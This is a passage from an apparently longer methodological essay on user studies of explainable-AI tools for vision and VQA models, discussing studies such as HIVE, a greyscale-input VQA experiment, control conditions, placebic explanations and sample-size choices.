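The distinction task avoids the problem of default trust. Workers saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would score 25%. On bird photographs the classifier had labeled correctly, workers scored 71.2% with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. On misclassified photographs, they scored only 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

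Workers also had to say which of the four species the classifier had chosen. When the classifier was wrong, workers shown Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its choice 53.6% of the time, twice as often as they identified the correct species. The heatmaps therefore contained some information about which species the classifier had chosen but almost none about whether that choice was correct.

Workers still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

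### Did HIVE misrepresent prototype models?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to how HIVE tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people don't agree on what each option means. They also object to the rectangles that mark each prototype, because a rectangle can include part of the bird when the model was responding to the background. Finally, HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one was activated, although many of these models add up the activations of all their prototypes to reach a decision.

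In one experiment, participants saw the ten most activated prototypes for an image, each with an outline of the active area, a relative confidence and a class number. They then guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and between 85.4% and 92.9% for three related models, but only 48.8% for a fifth model, ProtoPool.

These scores don't contradict HIVE, because participants predicted the model's decision and did not judge whether it was correct. The task was also quite easy. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12, a participant can answer "12" without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. When they asked people whether a prototype and the matching part of the image showed the same thing, ProtoPNet's pairs passed only 40.4% of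 the time.

The objections to the display are fair, and a better display might have raised ProtoPNet's scores in HIVE. But those objections don't apply to the Grad-CAM and BagNet results. The objection to ratings doesn't apply to the distinction task, in which workers chose one of four options.

### A system that couldn't see colour

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether written explanations help people notice what a VQA system can't do. They gave the system greyscale versions of some images, while participants saw all of them in colour and didn't know about the change. If explanations reveal a system's limits, participants who read them should have noticed that it was bad at recognising colours in particular.

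The 160 participants were native English speakers with normal colour vision. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. Each person rated 32 items from a pool of 128, which came from three research models published between 2018 and 2023. Half of the items used photographs and half used CLEVR scenes. The researchers chose only questions that a model had answered correctly with the colour image and incorrectly with the greyscale version, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of every error.

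For each item, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, that it understood the scene, and that it was competent overall. These are the average ratings for the greyscale items:

| Rated ability | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
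| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour. Some of the increase may be justified, because the system could still detect shapes, and a good description of them is evidence of that. But it could not detect colours at all, so the higher colour rating is a mistake.

Sieker and colleagues did report weak evidence that the explanations helped people locate the fault. Participants rated colour 0.26 points below the average of the other three specific abilities without explanations, and 0.37 points below it with them.

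It was probably so weak because the explanations mentioned colours anyway. One model was asked whether a scene had more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. It wrongly answered yes and cited a large yellow cylinder, although its input contained no yellow. It could have taken the colour from the question. In photographs, a model can also guess colours from familiar objects, such as green for trees.

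The experiment also made the fault harder to find than it would be in practice. Every participant saw a mixture of models, datasets, and colour and greyscale items, so they had no chance to learn how one broken system behaves. Someone who used the same broken system for a week might notice that it kept getting colours wrong, with or without explanations. The study also measured opinions about the system's abilities, so we can't infer from it how many more wrong answers people would have accepted.

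### Judging an answer without seeing the picture

Unlike participants in the colour study, those in *Believing without Seeing* couldn't check each answer against the picture. They saw a question, a VLM's answer and its written explanation, and chose "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". A blind person who asks a VLM about a photograph is in the same situation.

The researchers tested whether a score for the quality of the explanation would help. They calculated two scores, each between 0 and 1:

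- Visual fidelity measures whether the explanation describes the image accurately. GPT-4o turns the details in the explanation into yes/no questions, then answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
- Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. A language model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option, and the score is the support for the VLM's answer divided by the total support for all options.

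For example, a VLM answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock and shadows but not the time on the clock. Only half of the explanation's details were accurate, so visual fidelity was 0.50. Support was 0.98 for "noon" but also 0.72 for "afternoon", so contrastiveness was only 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of about 0.29, which would give a user good reason to doubt the answer.

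In the main experiment, 30 people per condition judged 10 answers each, which gives 300 judgements. The answers came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a fairly small VLM from 2023, and half of them were wrong. One control group saw explanations without a score, and another saw a random number presented as the AI's confidence. The published percentages for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, imply the following counts:

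| What participants saw with the explanation | Right answers: accepted | Right: rejected | Right: unsure | Wrong answers: accepted | Wrong: rejected | Wrong: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 118 | 21 | 11 | 91 | 44 | 15 |
| Random score | 104 | 27 | 19 | 76 | 50 | 24 |
| Combined score | 122 | 13 | 15 | 68 | 69 | 13 |

The combined score raised accuracy from 59.1% to 70.2% and cut over-reliance from 60.7% to 45.3%.

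However, the random score also cut over-reliance, by 10 points. It made people more hesitant overall, so they accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, and their accuracy barely changed (59.9%). Judged by over-reliance alone, the random score would have looked about two thirds as useful as the real one. The better evidence for the combined score is that people who saw it rejected 25 more wrong answers than the group without a score and accepted slightly more right ones.

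Participants seem to have treated each score as a general confidence rating regardless of its label, so the study doesn't show that they understood the scores. When the researchers showed the combined score under the name of either component, accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 70.2% and over-reliance between 44.4% and 45.3%. Under-reliance varied more with the label, from 8.7% to 16.0%.

If so, the VLM's own confidence might have worked as well. On A-OKVQA, the probability LLaVA gave its answer was better calibrated than the combined score, although it was much worse on a harder set of questions. No group of participants saw this probability. The combined score also relied on GPT-4o, which answered 91.0% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, compared with 69.6% for LLaVA. Part of the benefit may therefore come from running a stronger model on the picture, and a user with access to GPT-4o could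 ask it the question directly.

### What to do with "unsure"

The researchers calculated accuracy only from definite judgements. Without a score, 162 of the 274 definite judgements were correct (59.1%). The paper describes over-reliance in the same way, but the reported rates include "unsure" responses in the denominator. Participants accepted 91 of 150 wrong answers (60.7%), and excluding the 15 "unsure" responses would raise the rate to 91 of 135 (67.4%). When "unsure" responses are included, anyone who always answers "unsure" has an over-reliance rate of zero.

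This made little difference in the main experiment, where "unsure" answers were fairly rare. If they count as errors, the gain from the combined score shrinks from 11.1 points to 9.7.

It matters much more in a supplementary experiment with three stages. Participants first judged each answer on its own, then again with the explanation, and finally with a quality score as well. At the first stage, between 58% and 86% of responses were "unsure", depending on the group. These are the results for the group that saw a visual fidelity score at the last stage, again with counts worked out from the published percentages:

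| | Answer only | + explanation | + visual fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 70 | 154 | 181 |
| Incorrect judgements | 34 | 89 | 104 |
| Unsure | 196 | 57 | 15 |
| Accuracy without "unsure" | 67.3% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy if "unsure" counts as wrong | 23.3% | 51.3% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy if "unsure" earns half a point | 56.0% | 60.8% | 62.8% |

Both measures of accuracy are misleading. Explanations lowered accuracy on the first measure, but it leaves out "unsure" responses and so compares different sets of questions. At the start, people judged only the third of the answers they felt able to judge, and those were probably the easier ones. The second measure, on which explanations more than doubled accuracy, counts "unsure" as a mistake, although it is a sensible response from someone who can't see the picture.

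Half a point for "unsure" is a reasonable compromise here, because a person who guessed would be right about half the time. It also matches the bonus scheme, which paid 10 cents for a correct judgement, deducted 10 cents for an incorrect one and gave nothing for "unsure". But the bonus applied only to the last stage, so participants had little reason to commit to a judgement earlier, especially since they knew more information was coming. "Unsure" should earn more than half a point when accepting a wrong answer is dangerous, as with a question about the dose on a medicine bottle.

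The apparent drop in accuracy from 67.3% to 63.4% could also be chance. Seven groups judged A-OKVQA questions in this experiment, and all of them saw the same kind of information in the first two stages, first the answer alone and then the explanation. Their first-stage accuracy, excluding "unsure" responses, ranged from 47.1% to 67.3%. Across all seven groups, accuracy was 59.4% with the answer alone and 60.6% with the explanation, while "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24%. The explanations made people much more willing to decide, but their decisions were about as accurate as before. If "unsure" is counted as half correct, accuracy rises by about 5 percentage points.

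### Errors in a model's reasoning

Current VLMs often write out their reasoning step by step, which gives people more to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 crowd workers would notice errors in such reasoning. Workers saw an image, a description of an everyday situation, a judgement about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind that judgement. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers planted errors in some versions. The table shows how often workers said the reasoning contained an error.

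| Planted error | Final judgement matches the majority view | Final judgement contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| A missing step | 31% | 48% |
| A contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| An invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people examine reasoning less critically when they agree with its outcome. The first row suggests a simpler explanation. When the final judgement was one that most people reject, workers reported more errors even in reasoning where nobody had planted any. If we subtract these false alarms, they noticed invented details 47 points more often than chance suspicion would explain when the judgement matched the majority view, and 51 points more often when it didn't. They were more suspicious of conclusions they disliked, but hardly better at finding the errors. (The false alarms may be partly justified, since an argument for the wrong conclusion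 usually has something wrong with it.)

Confident wording also made workers less likely to report errors. When the researchers added words like "definitely" and "clearly" to reasoning that led to an incorrect judgement, the share of workers who reported an error fell from 62.3% to 52.0%. Their agreement with the judgement hardly changed, from 2.52 to 2.46 on a seven-point scale, so measuring only agreement would not have revealed this effect.

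AI models that judge answers have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge VQA answers and found that adding a plausible justification lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by 12.7 percentage points. Like Carla, the models became more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in how well they told right from wrong.

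### When explanations do seem to help

Some recent studies report more positive results, though not all of them measured decisions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss and Schmitt, 2026), multimodal models wrote explanations of heatmaps and similar displays. The 128 participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. These increases are hard to count as a success, because people in the colour study also gave higher ratings to a system that was failing.

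The evaluation in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) did test whether people could judge answers. The model answers questions about documents and draws a box around where it found the answer. In a small study, participants using these displays could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and they could often work out the correct answer from the display alone. This is plausible because the box shows people where to look. For example, if the question is about the total on an invoice and the box surrounds the date, people can see the mistake.

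Access to the evidence may also explain a result from research on text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants had the source documents and often used them to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

Participants in the colour study had the full-colour picture and still overrated the system, so being able to check the evidence can't be enough by itself. But they were rating the system's abilities, which a picture doesn't show directly. A fairer test would show people a current VLM's answers, vary whether they also get the explanation, the picture, both or neither, and record which answers they accept. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

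## What should a tool be compared with?

A user study measures how much better people do with a tool than with whatever the comparison group gets instead, so the same tool can look useful or useless depending on what that group gets. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers decided whether beer reviews were positive or negative. They were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with an AI system's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when the words that had most influenced the recommendation were also highlighted. The version with highlights looks useful compared with working alone, but not compared with the recommendation and confidence without highlights.

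### What each comparison isolates

| What the comparison group gets | What the difference from the tool group measures |
|---|---|
| The same task without the tool's displays | The effect of the whole package, including instruction in reading the displays and any extra time people spend |
| A simpler display, such as a bar chart or a few similar examples | Whether the more elaborate display is worth having |
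| The model's answer with its confidence | What the explanation adds to a single number |
| A random or deliberately wrong explanation | Whether the explanation's content matters, or only its presence |
| Practice with feedback on the model's answers | Whether the tool teaches people more than experience with the model does |
| The tool with one part removed | What that part adds when people have all the others |

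Each comparison is valid only if the conditions are otherwise the same, and feedback is easy to get wrong. In the 2018 VQA experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, feedback improved predictions far more than explanations did. If feedback had been given only to the group with the tool, its effect would have been attributed to the tool. Bansal and colleagues told all participants after each decision whether they had been right, so their comparison measures what explanations add beyond what people learn from experience.

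When people use a model's advice to make decisions, researchers should also report how well the model does on its own. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which people who were given explanations did worse than the model alone. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model's own accuracy was 87.0%. The explanations may have helped people, but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

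### The MultiViz no-visualisation condition

In the error-sorting study, people agreed much more about the causes of a model's errors when they had MultiViz. The group without it saw only the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. For LXMERT, the tool group also had:

- the full MultiViz page;
- all the boxes that the object detector had drawn;
- second-order gradients for any words they chose, which took two to three seconds to compute;
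- instruction in how to read these displays.

The comparison therefore shows that the whole package changed people's labels, but not which part was responsible. The instruction alone could account for some of the agreement, because people who know how to read the boxes and gradients can all check the boxes first and then the gradients. The group without the tool had to rely on intuition. According to Liang and colleagues, they tended to blame perception when an object looked hard to detect, and prediction when the question required complex reasoning. Five people will apply such hunches differently. If an instructor had told them to choose "perception" whenever the object covered less than a tenth of the picture and "prediction" otherwise, they would have agreed almost perfectly without learning anything about the model.

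Liang and colleagues say they did not test any intermediate conditions because errors can occur at every stage, so removing a stage from MultiViz would by definition severely impair its ability to detect errors at that stage.

Without the gradients, people should find it harder to tell interaction errors from prediction errors, but they could still use the boxes to identify perception errors. An experiment could test this prediction. If agreement on interaction errors stayed the same, the gradients had not contributed much. The argument would also rule out the comparison that Liang and colleagues did make, since their no-visualisation group lost every stage at once. They did remove parts of the tool in their studies of model simulation and feature naming, and the results suggest that the similar examples mattered more than the heatmaps.

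A study could also remove some parts of the page and still leave evidence for every category. Participants said they used the boxes and attributions to check perception, and that the gradients were the most helpful display for checking interactions, ahead of DIME. A group with only the boxes, attributions and gradients could still follow the whole procedure. If its members agreed as often as the group with the full page, the features, similar examples and weights would be unnecessary for this task.

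The paper also uses the label "no viz" for two different conditions. In the error study, participants saw no displays at all. In the feature-naming study, they saw the retrieved examples without highlights, but MultiViz had selected those examples. Readers who compare the two results might think that people can name features quite well without the tool.

### Removing parts one at a time

When researchers remove parts of a tool, the result can depend on which other parts remain. Suppose people sort 50% of errors correctly without any displays, 70% with a heatmap, 70% with boxes and 70% with both, because the two displays contain the same information. Removing either display from the full tool doesn't change accuracy, so both look useless. If researchers instead add the displays one at a time, the first appears to produce the whole 20-point gain. Researchers need all four groups to see that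 the displays are interchangeable: neither, heatmap only, boxes only, and both.

In the simulation study, Liang and colleagues mostly added stages in a fixed order. They also asked participants whether the overview page or the feature pages had been more useful for each item. Participants chose the feature pages on 31.7% of items when those pages showed only what activated each feature in the current item, 61.7% when they also showed similar examples, and 80.0% when they showed the weights as well. These ratings are consistent with similar examples being valuable, but people may also prefer whichever page contains more. The ratings also don't measure whether participants would have predicted worse without the page they preferred.

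### Explanations with little or no content

People may trust a system more just because it gives a reason. In an experiment at a library photocopier, 60% of people let a stranger go first when the stranger gave no reason. This rose to 94% when the stranger claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the stranger said only that they had to make copies.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw nearly empty ones, for example that the app needed their details because the algorithm needed them. The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty.

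The three groups gave median ratings of 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, respectively, when asked whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nobody in the group that received no explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues suggest using empty explanations as a baseline so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. This is good advice, but their own evidence for it is weak. The groups were very small, and the empty explanations weren't quite empty. One told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this claim rather than to the presence of an explanation.

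For a heatmap, the equivalent is a map that has nothing to do with the prediction. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 crowd workers who guessed people's ages from photographs. All the predictions came from the same image model, so the researchers could vary the quality of the heatmaps without changing the quality of the advice. They used three kinds of heatmap:

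- real heatmaps, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face;
- heatmaps from a flawed model, which had learned from altered photographs in which the brightness of the background gave away the age;
- random blobs near the edge of the picture.

Each group had about 83 people, who guessed ten ages each.

| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
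| + prediction | 8.4 |
| + prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| + prediction and heatmap from the flawed model | 8.5 |
| + prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| + prediction from "Pat", a friendly robot | 8.0 |

The real heatmap and prediction together reduced the error by 2 years compared with the photograph alone, but by only 0.4 years compared with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving the model a name and a picture of a robot, and describing it as an imperfect teammate, worked as well as the real heatmap.

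Faulty heatmaps didn't significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's predictions. But the results don't rule out a substantial effect. The random heatmaps could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the predictions, and the researchers describe differences of about a year as sizeable. It may also have been reasonable to keep trusting the model, because its predictions were just as good whichever heatmap people saw. One participant noted that the model was poor at recognising faces but that its ages sounded mostly right. To find out whether bad heatmaps help people notice a bad model, researchers would have to pair them with bad predictions too.

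Other measures of trust can give a different result. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them. People may think less of a system because of its strange explanations but still use its answers.

The uninformative reference images in the forced-choice study and the random confidence score in *Believing without Seeing* were controls, like the faulty heatmaps. A tool that does no better than such a control may still change people's behaviour, but probably not by giving them information about the model.

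### Would something simpler do?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included several simple alternatives to heatmaps. They asked 320 online participants to accept or reject the labels that an image classifier had given to photographs. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and all but one group also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
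- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that best support the label;
- a heatmap from software that finds the most prominent object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three training pictures with that label that were most similar to the photograph.

Each group had at least 30 people, and each person judged 30 images. Half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs of many kinds of objects, and the others had to tell dog breeds apart.

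| What participants saw | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| + Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| + Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| + prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| + similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The prominent-object heatmap is a clever control because it directs attention to a sensible place without giving any information about the classifier. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM was only half a point better than this control. Similar pictures did significantly better than both, although Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant difference between similar pictures and confidence alone. The confidence-only baseline was also fairly strong, since all participants saw a definition of the label and three random pictures of that kind of object before every question. The similar pictures could therefore help only by being closer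 to the photograph or by staying on screen during the decision.

The ranking also depended on the choice of images. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, partly because the researchers had altered some to fool it. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group managed on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on unaltered images, with right and wrong labels in the same proportions as in the original datasets. By this estimate, people shown similar pictures went from one of the worst groups on dogs to the best, with 82.9%. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps scored up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for those shown only the classifier's confidence.

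A greater willingness to accept labels could explain much of this, since most of the explanations made people accept more of them. As in Carla's case, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the labels are right. If people accept 10 percentage points more of all labels, their accuracy falls by 3.3 points on the test images, but it would rise by 4.7 points if the classifier had its usual ImageNet accuracy of 73%. A study can have this problem even with a well-chosen comparison group.

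Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning experts. The six who saw similar pictures scored 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 68.0%. But no expert saw the model's confidence alone, so we can't tell whether the pictures raised scores or the heatmaps lowered them.

Bansal and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison with confidence alone, although their tasks involved only text. They tested 1,626 people, about 100 per condition, on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would not be the best strategy. For the reviews, they also corrected the classifiers' confidence scores, which didn't match how often the classifiers were right. Using the uncorrected scores would have made confidence an unfairly weak baseline.

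No explanations, even those written by people, significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone on any of the tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that these mistakes were so easy to spot that people learned to rely on the AI less.

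### Elaborate charts against a plain one

A display can also be more elaborate than necessary. SHAP, a popular attribution method, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. Its software can show each feature's contribution in a plain bar chart, a waterfall plot (in which each bar starts where the previous one ends) or a force plot (in which positive and negative contributions point in opposite directions along a line). The waterfall and force plots also show how the contributions add up to the prediction.

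*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three in two experiments with 546 participants in total. The model predicted house prices from a table of 12 features, so it was not multimodal. Participants answered questions about which features mattered most, whether they raised or lowered the price, and what their combined effect was.

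The waterfall plot was no better than the bar chart when people saw it first, even for questions about combined effects. The force plot was worse. On basic questions in the original experiment, the statistical results imply that a typical participant would be right about 87% of the time with the bar chart and 77% with the force plot. In the follow-up experiment, Collaris and colleagues changed the layout of the waterfall and force plots to make them more intuitive, but this had little effect. They tentatively recommend the bar chart.

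The best display in a comparison can still mislead people. When Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants said the price would go up or down, although SHAP values don't contain this information. Participants may have relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime lowers house prices. Comparing charts only with each other would not show whether people learned this from the charts or already believed it.

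### Time on task

People who spend longer on a task when they have a tool may do better just because they looked more carefully. Liang and colleagues report about 15 hours of participants' time for the whole error-sorting study but don't give separate figures for the two groups. Participants assigned 330 labels, half of them with the tool, so they averaged about 2.7 minutes per label. If people without displays averaged one minute per label, those with MultiViz would have averaged about four and a half.

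Extra time also matters because developers could spend it diagnosing other errors. Suppose they correctly diagnose 80% of errors with a tool, at three minutes per error, and 70% without it, at one minute per error. In an hour, they would correctly diagnose 16 errors with the tool and 42 without it. The tool could still be worth using for a few important errors, but not for sorting hundreds of minor ones.

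Researchers can record how long people spend on each item, or give both groups the same fixed amount of time. In the age experiment, people took an average of 5.7 seconds per photograph without help, 5.2 seconds with the prediction and 5.9 seconds with the prediction and the real heatmap. The prediction made people more accurate even though they spent less time on each photograph, so extra time can't explain the improvement.

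### Separate groups or repeated measures?

The chart experiments show how practice can affect results when each participant uses more than one chart (a within-subjects design). Collaris and colleagues gave each participant two of the three charts, with a different house for each, and balanced the order across participants. The force plot's disadvantage was clearest when people saw it first. Those who saw it second had already practised with a bar chart or waterfall plot, which may have taught them how to read the force plot.

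Balancing the order doesn't always cancel out the effect of such practice. Suppose people with no previous experience score 60% without a heatmap and 70% with one. Suppose also that using the heatmap first raises their later score without it by 10 points, while starting without the heatmap raises their later score with it by only 2.

| Order | Score without heatmap | Score with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
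| Without heatmap first | 60% | 72% |
| With heatmap first | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 65% | 71% |

The averages differ by 6 points, but the heatmap's true benefit for newcomers is 10. The first round alone gives the correct figure, because no participant has any experience yet. Collaris and colleagues accounted for this by comparing separate groups in the first round, then using both rounds to study the effect of order.

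Separate groups are usually the safer choice for tools that teach people general patterns in a model's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues had a different reason for choosing them, which was that switching between types of explanation requires more training and may make the task harder. Repeated measures make more sense when people just need to read a chart correctly, and they need fewer participants. Collaris and colleagues estimated that each extra separate group would have required about 100 more people.

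### Four conditions for a VLM heatmap

Suppose a tool shows which parts of a photograph influenced a VLM's answer, and its makers want to know whether this helps people judge if the answer is right. They could assign people at random to four separate groups:

- **Answer only:** the photograph, the question and the VLM's answer.
- **Confidence:** the same, plus the VLM's confidence in its answer.
- **Unrelated heatmap:** the same as the confidence group, plus a heatmap that the tool produced for a different question about the same photograph.
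- **Real heatmap:** the same as the confidence group, plus the heatmap for the actual question.

Everyone judges the same items, half of which the VLM answered wrongly. Both heatmap groups get the same instructions, and the researchers tell the unrelated-heatmap group about the deception afterwards. The groups' hypothetical scores, in the order above, are 60%, 66%, 67% and 70%.

| Comparison | Difference | What it shows |
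|---|---|---|
| Confidence − answer only | 6 points | What the VLM's confidence adds |
| Unrelated heatmap − confidence | 1 point | The effect of seeing a heatmap that wasn't made for this question |
| Real heatmap − unrelated heatmap | 3 points | Whether it matters that the heatmap belongs to the question |
| Real heatmap − confidence | 4 points | The benefit of adding the tool for users who already see the confidence |
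| Unrelated heatmap − answer only | 7 points | How much people can improve without a heatmap for the right question |
| Real heatmap − answer only | 10 points | The effect of the whole package |

For someone deciding whether to add the heatmap, the relevant gain is 4 points. If the makers had only compared the real heatmap with the answer alone, they could have advertised a gain of 10 points, 6 of which come from the confidence score.

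The unrelated heatmap can itself mislead people. If the question is about a cup and the heatmap highlights a dog, people may wrongly conclude that the VLM overlooked the cup. If this lowered the group's score to 61%, the real heatmap would beat the unrelated one by 9 points but would still beat confidence alone by only 4. The makers therefore need to compare the real heatmap with both the unrelated heatmap and confidence alone.

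They should also use questions that aren't in the test to check how well the VLM's confidence matches its accuracy and, if necessary, to correct the confidence. They could add a fifth group that sees the confidence and a plain box around the most important region, to find out whether people need a heatmap at all.

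## How many participants and test items are enough?

In the hypothetical VLM experiment, people scored 4 points higher with the real heatmap than with the confidence score alone. Two groups of ten people could easily differ by that much even if neither saw a heatmap. The number of people and items a study needs depends on how large a difference it is meant to detect, how much people and items vary, and what the researchers want to conclude.

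### Why most samples are small

Testing a complicated tool takes a long time. In the MultiViz simulation study, 15 unpaid volunteers spent a total of 35 hours predicting answers on three datasets, or about 2.3 minutes per prediction. An instructor first had to teach them to read the displays. Specialists are harder to recruit, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study.

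Small samples are also common. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) covers 560 user studies from CHI 2014, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The most common number of participants was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. After removing extreme cases, Caine found that in-person experiments averaged 17 participants for within-subjects designs and 26 for between-subjects designs. Remote studies were much larger, with a median of 77 participants.

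A newer survey gives a higher figure. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) found a median sample of 40 participants in 1,692 CHI papers from 2019 to 2023 that reported statistical tests. This doesn't necessarily mean that studies have grown, because Caine also counted interviews and other studies without statistics. For explanations in particular, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The average was 95, and 81 of the studies had fewer than 100.

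Researchers rarely explain how they chose these numbers. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies and found that most gave no reason for their sample size. Caine warns reviewers not to reject a study because its sample feels too small. Each additional participant adds some information, though less than the one before, so there is no threshold at which a sample becomes valid, and whether it is too small depends on the study's purpose.

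### Finding faults in a tool or measuring its benefit

Small samples are good for finding usability problems, such as a button nobody notices or a colour scale people read backwards. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer described this with a simple model in 1993. If each user has a probability λ of running into a given problem, then n users will find

share of problems found = 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

If each user has a 30% chance of finding a given problem (λ = 0.3), five users find 83% of the problems and ten find 97%. Finding rare problems takes more people. With λ = 0.05, five users find only 23%. Caine cites experts who recommend three to five people for think-aloud tests and eight to twelve for usability tests.

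Small studies can find design problems because one person is enough to show that a problem exists. If a participant thinks that red marks the unimportant regions, the designers know they have something to fix. But one person who predicts 16 of 20 answers correctly doesn't show that the tool helps, since the same person might have predicted 15 without it. To measure a benefit, researchers have to separate the tool's effect from the ordinary differences between people, and they can learn very little about those differences from five participants.

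In interview studies, researchers often keep recruiting until more participants stop raising new points, which is called saturation. They can't know in advance how many interviews this will take, and they can't infer from saturation how common each opinion is.

### Three people per group

In the MultiViz study, the three people who saw the full tool correctly predicted an average of 81.7% of LXMERT's answers, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Each person made 20 predictions, so scores were multiples of 5%, and the three scores must have been 80%, 80% and 85%. The group that saw only input importance averaged 55.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, so all three people scored 55%.

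We can test this difference without assuming anything about how scores are distributed. If the displays made no difference, each of the six people would have had the same score in either group, and the difference between the groups would depend only on how people happened to be divided. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three. One puts the three highest scores in the full-tool group, as happened here, and another puts them in the other group. A difference this large in either direction would therefore occur by chance in 2 of 20 cases, which gives p = 0.10.

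With three people per group, an exact permutation test can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however large the difference between the groups is.

| People per group | Ways to divide them | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

A t-test on the same six scores gives p ≈ 0.0001, but this result depends on the tiny spread within the two groups, and the spread among three people is too unreliable to support such a strong conclusion. Three people can have similar scores by luck, and another group, which saw everything except the weights, had scores of 55%, 75% and 85%.

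But the permutation test may understate the evidence, because it leaves out the other nine participants. If we number the five groups by how many stages they saw, the correlation between group number and the 15 individual scores is 0.76 (p ≈ 0.001). On the film genre dataset it is about 0.6 (p ≈ 0.02). If people were assigned to groups at random, this is fairly good evidence that participants predicted these models better when they saw more of MultiViz. It doesn't show which stages helped, and it applies only to the 20 items in each test.

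### Sixty answers from three people

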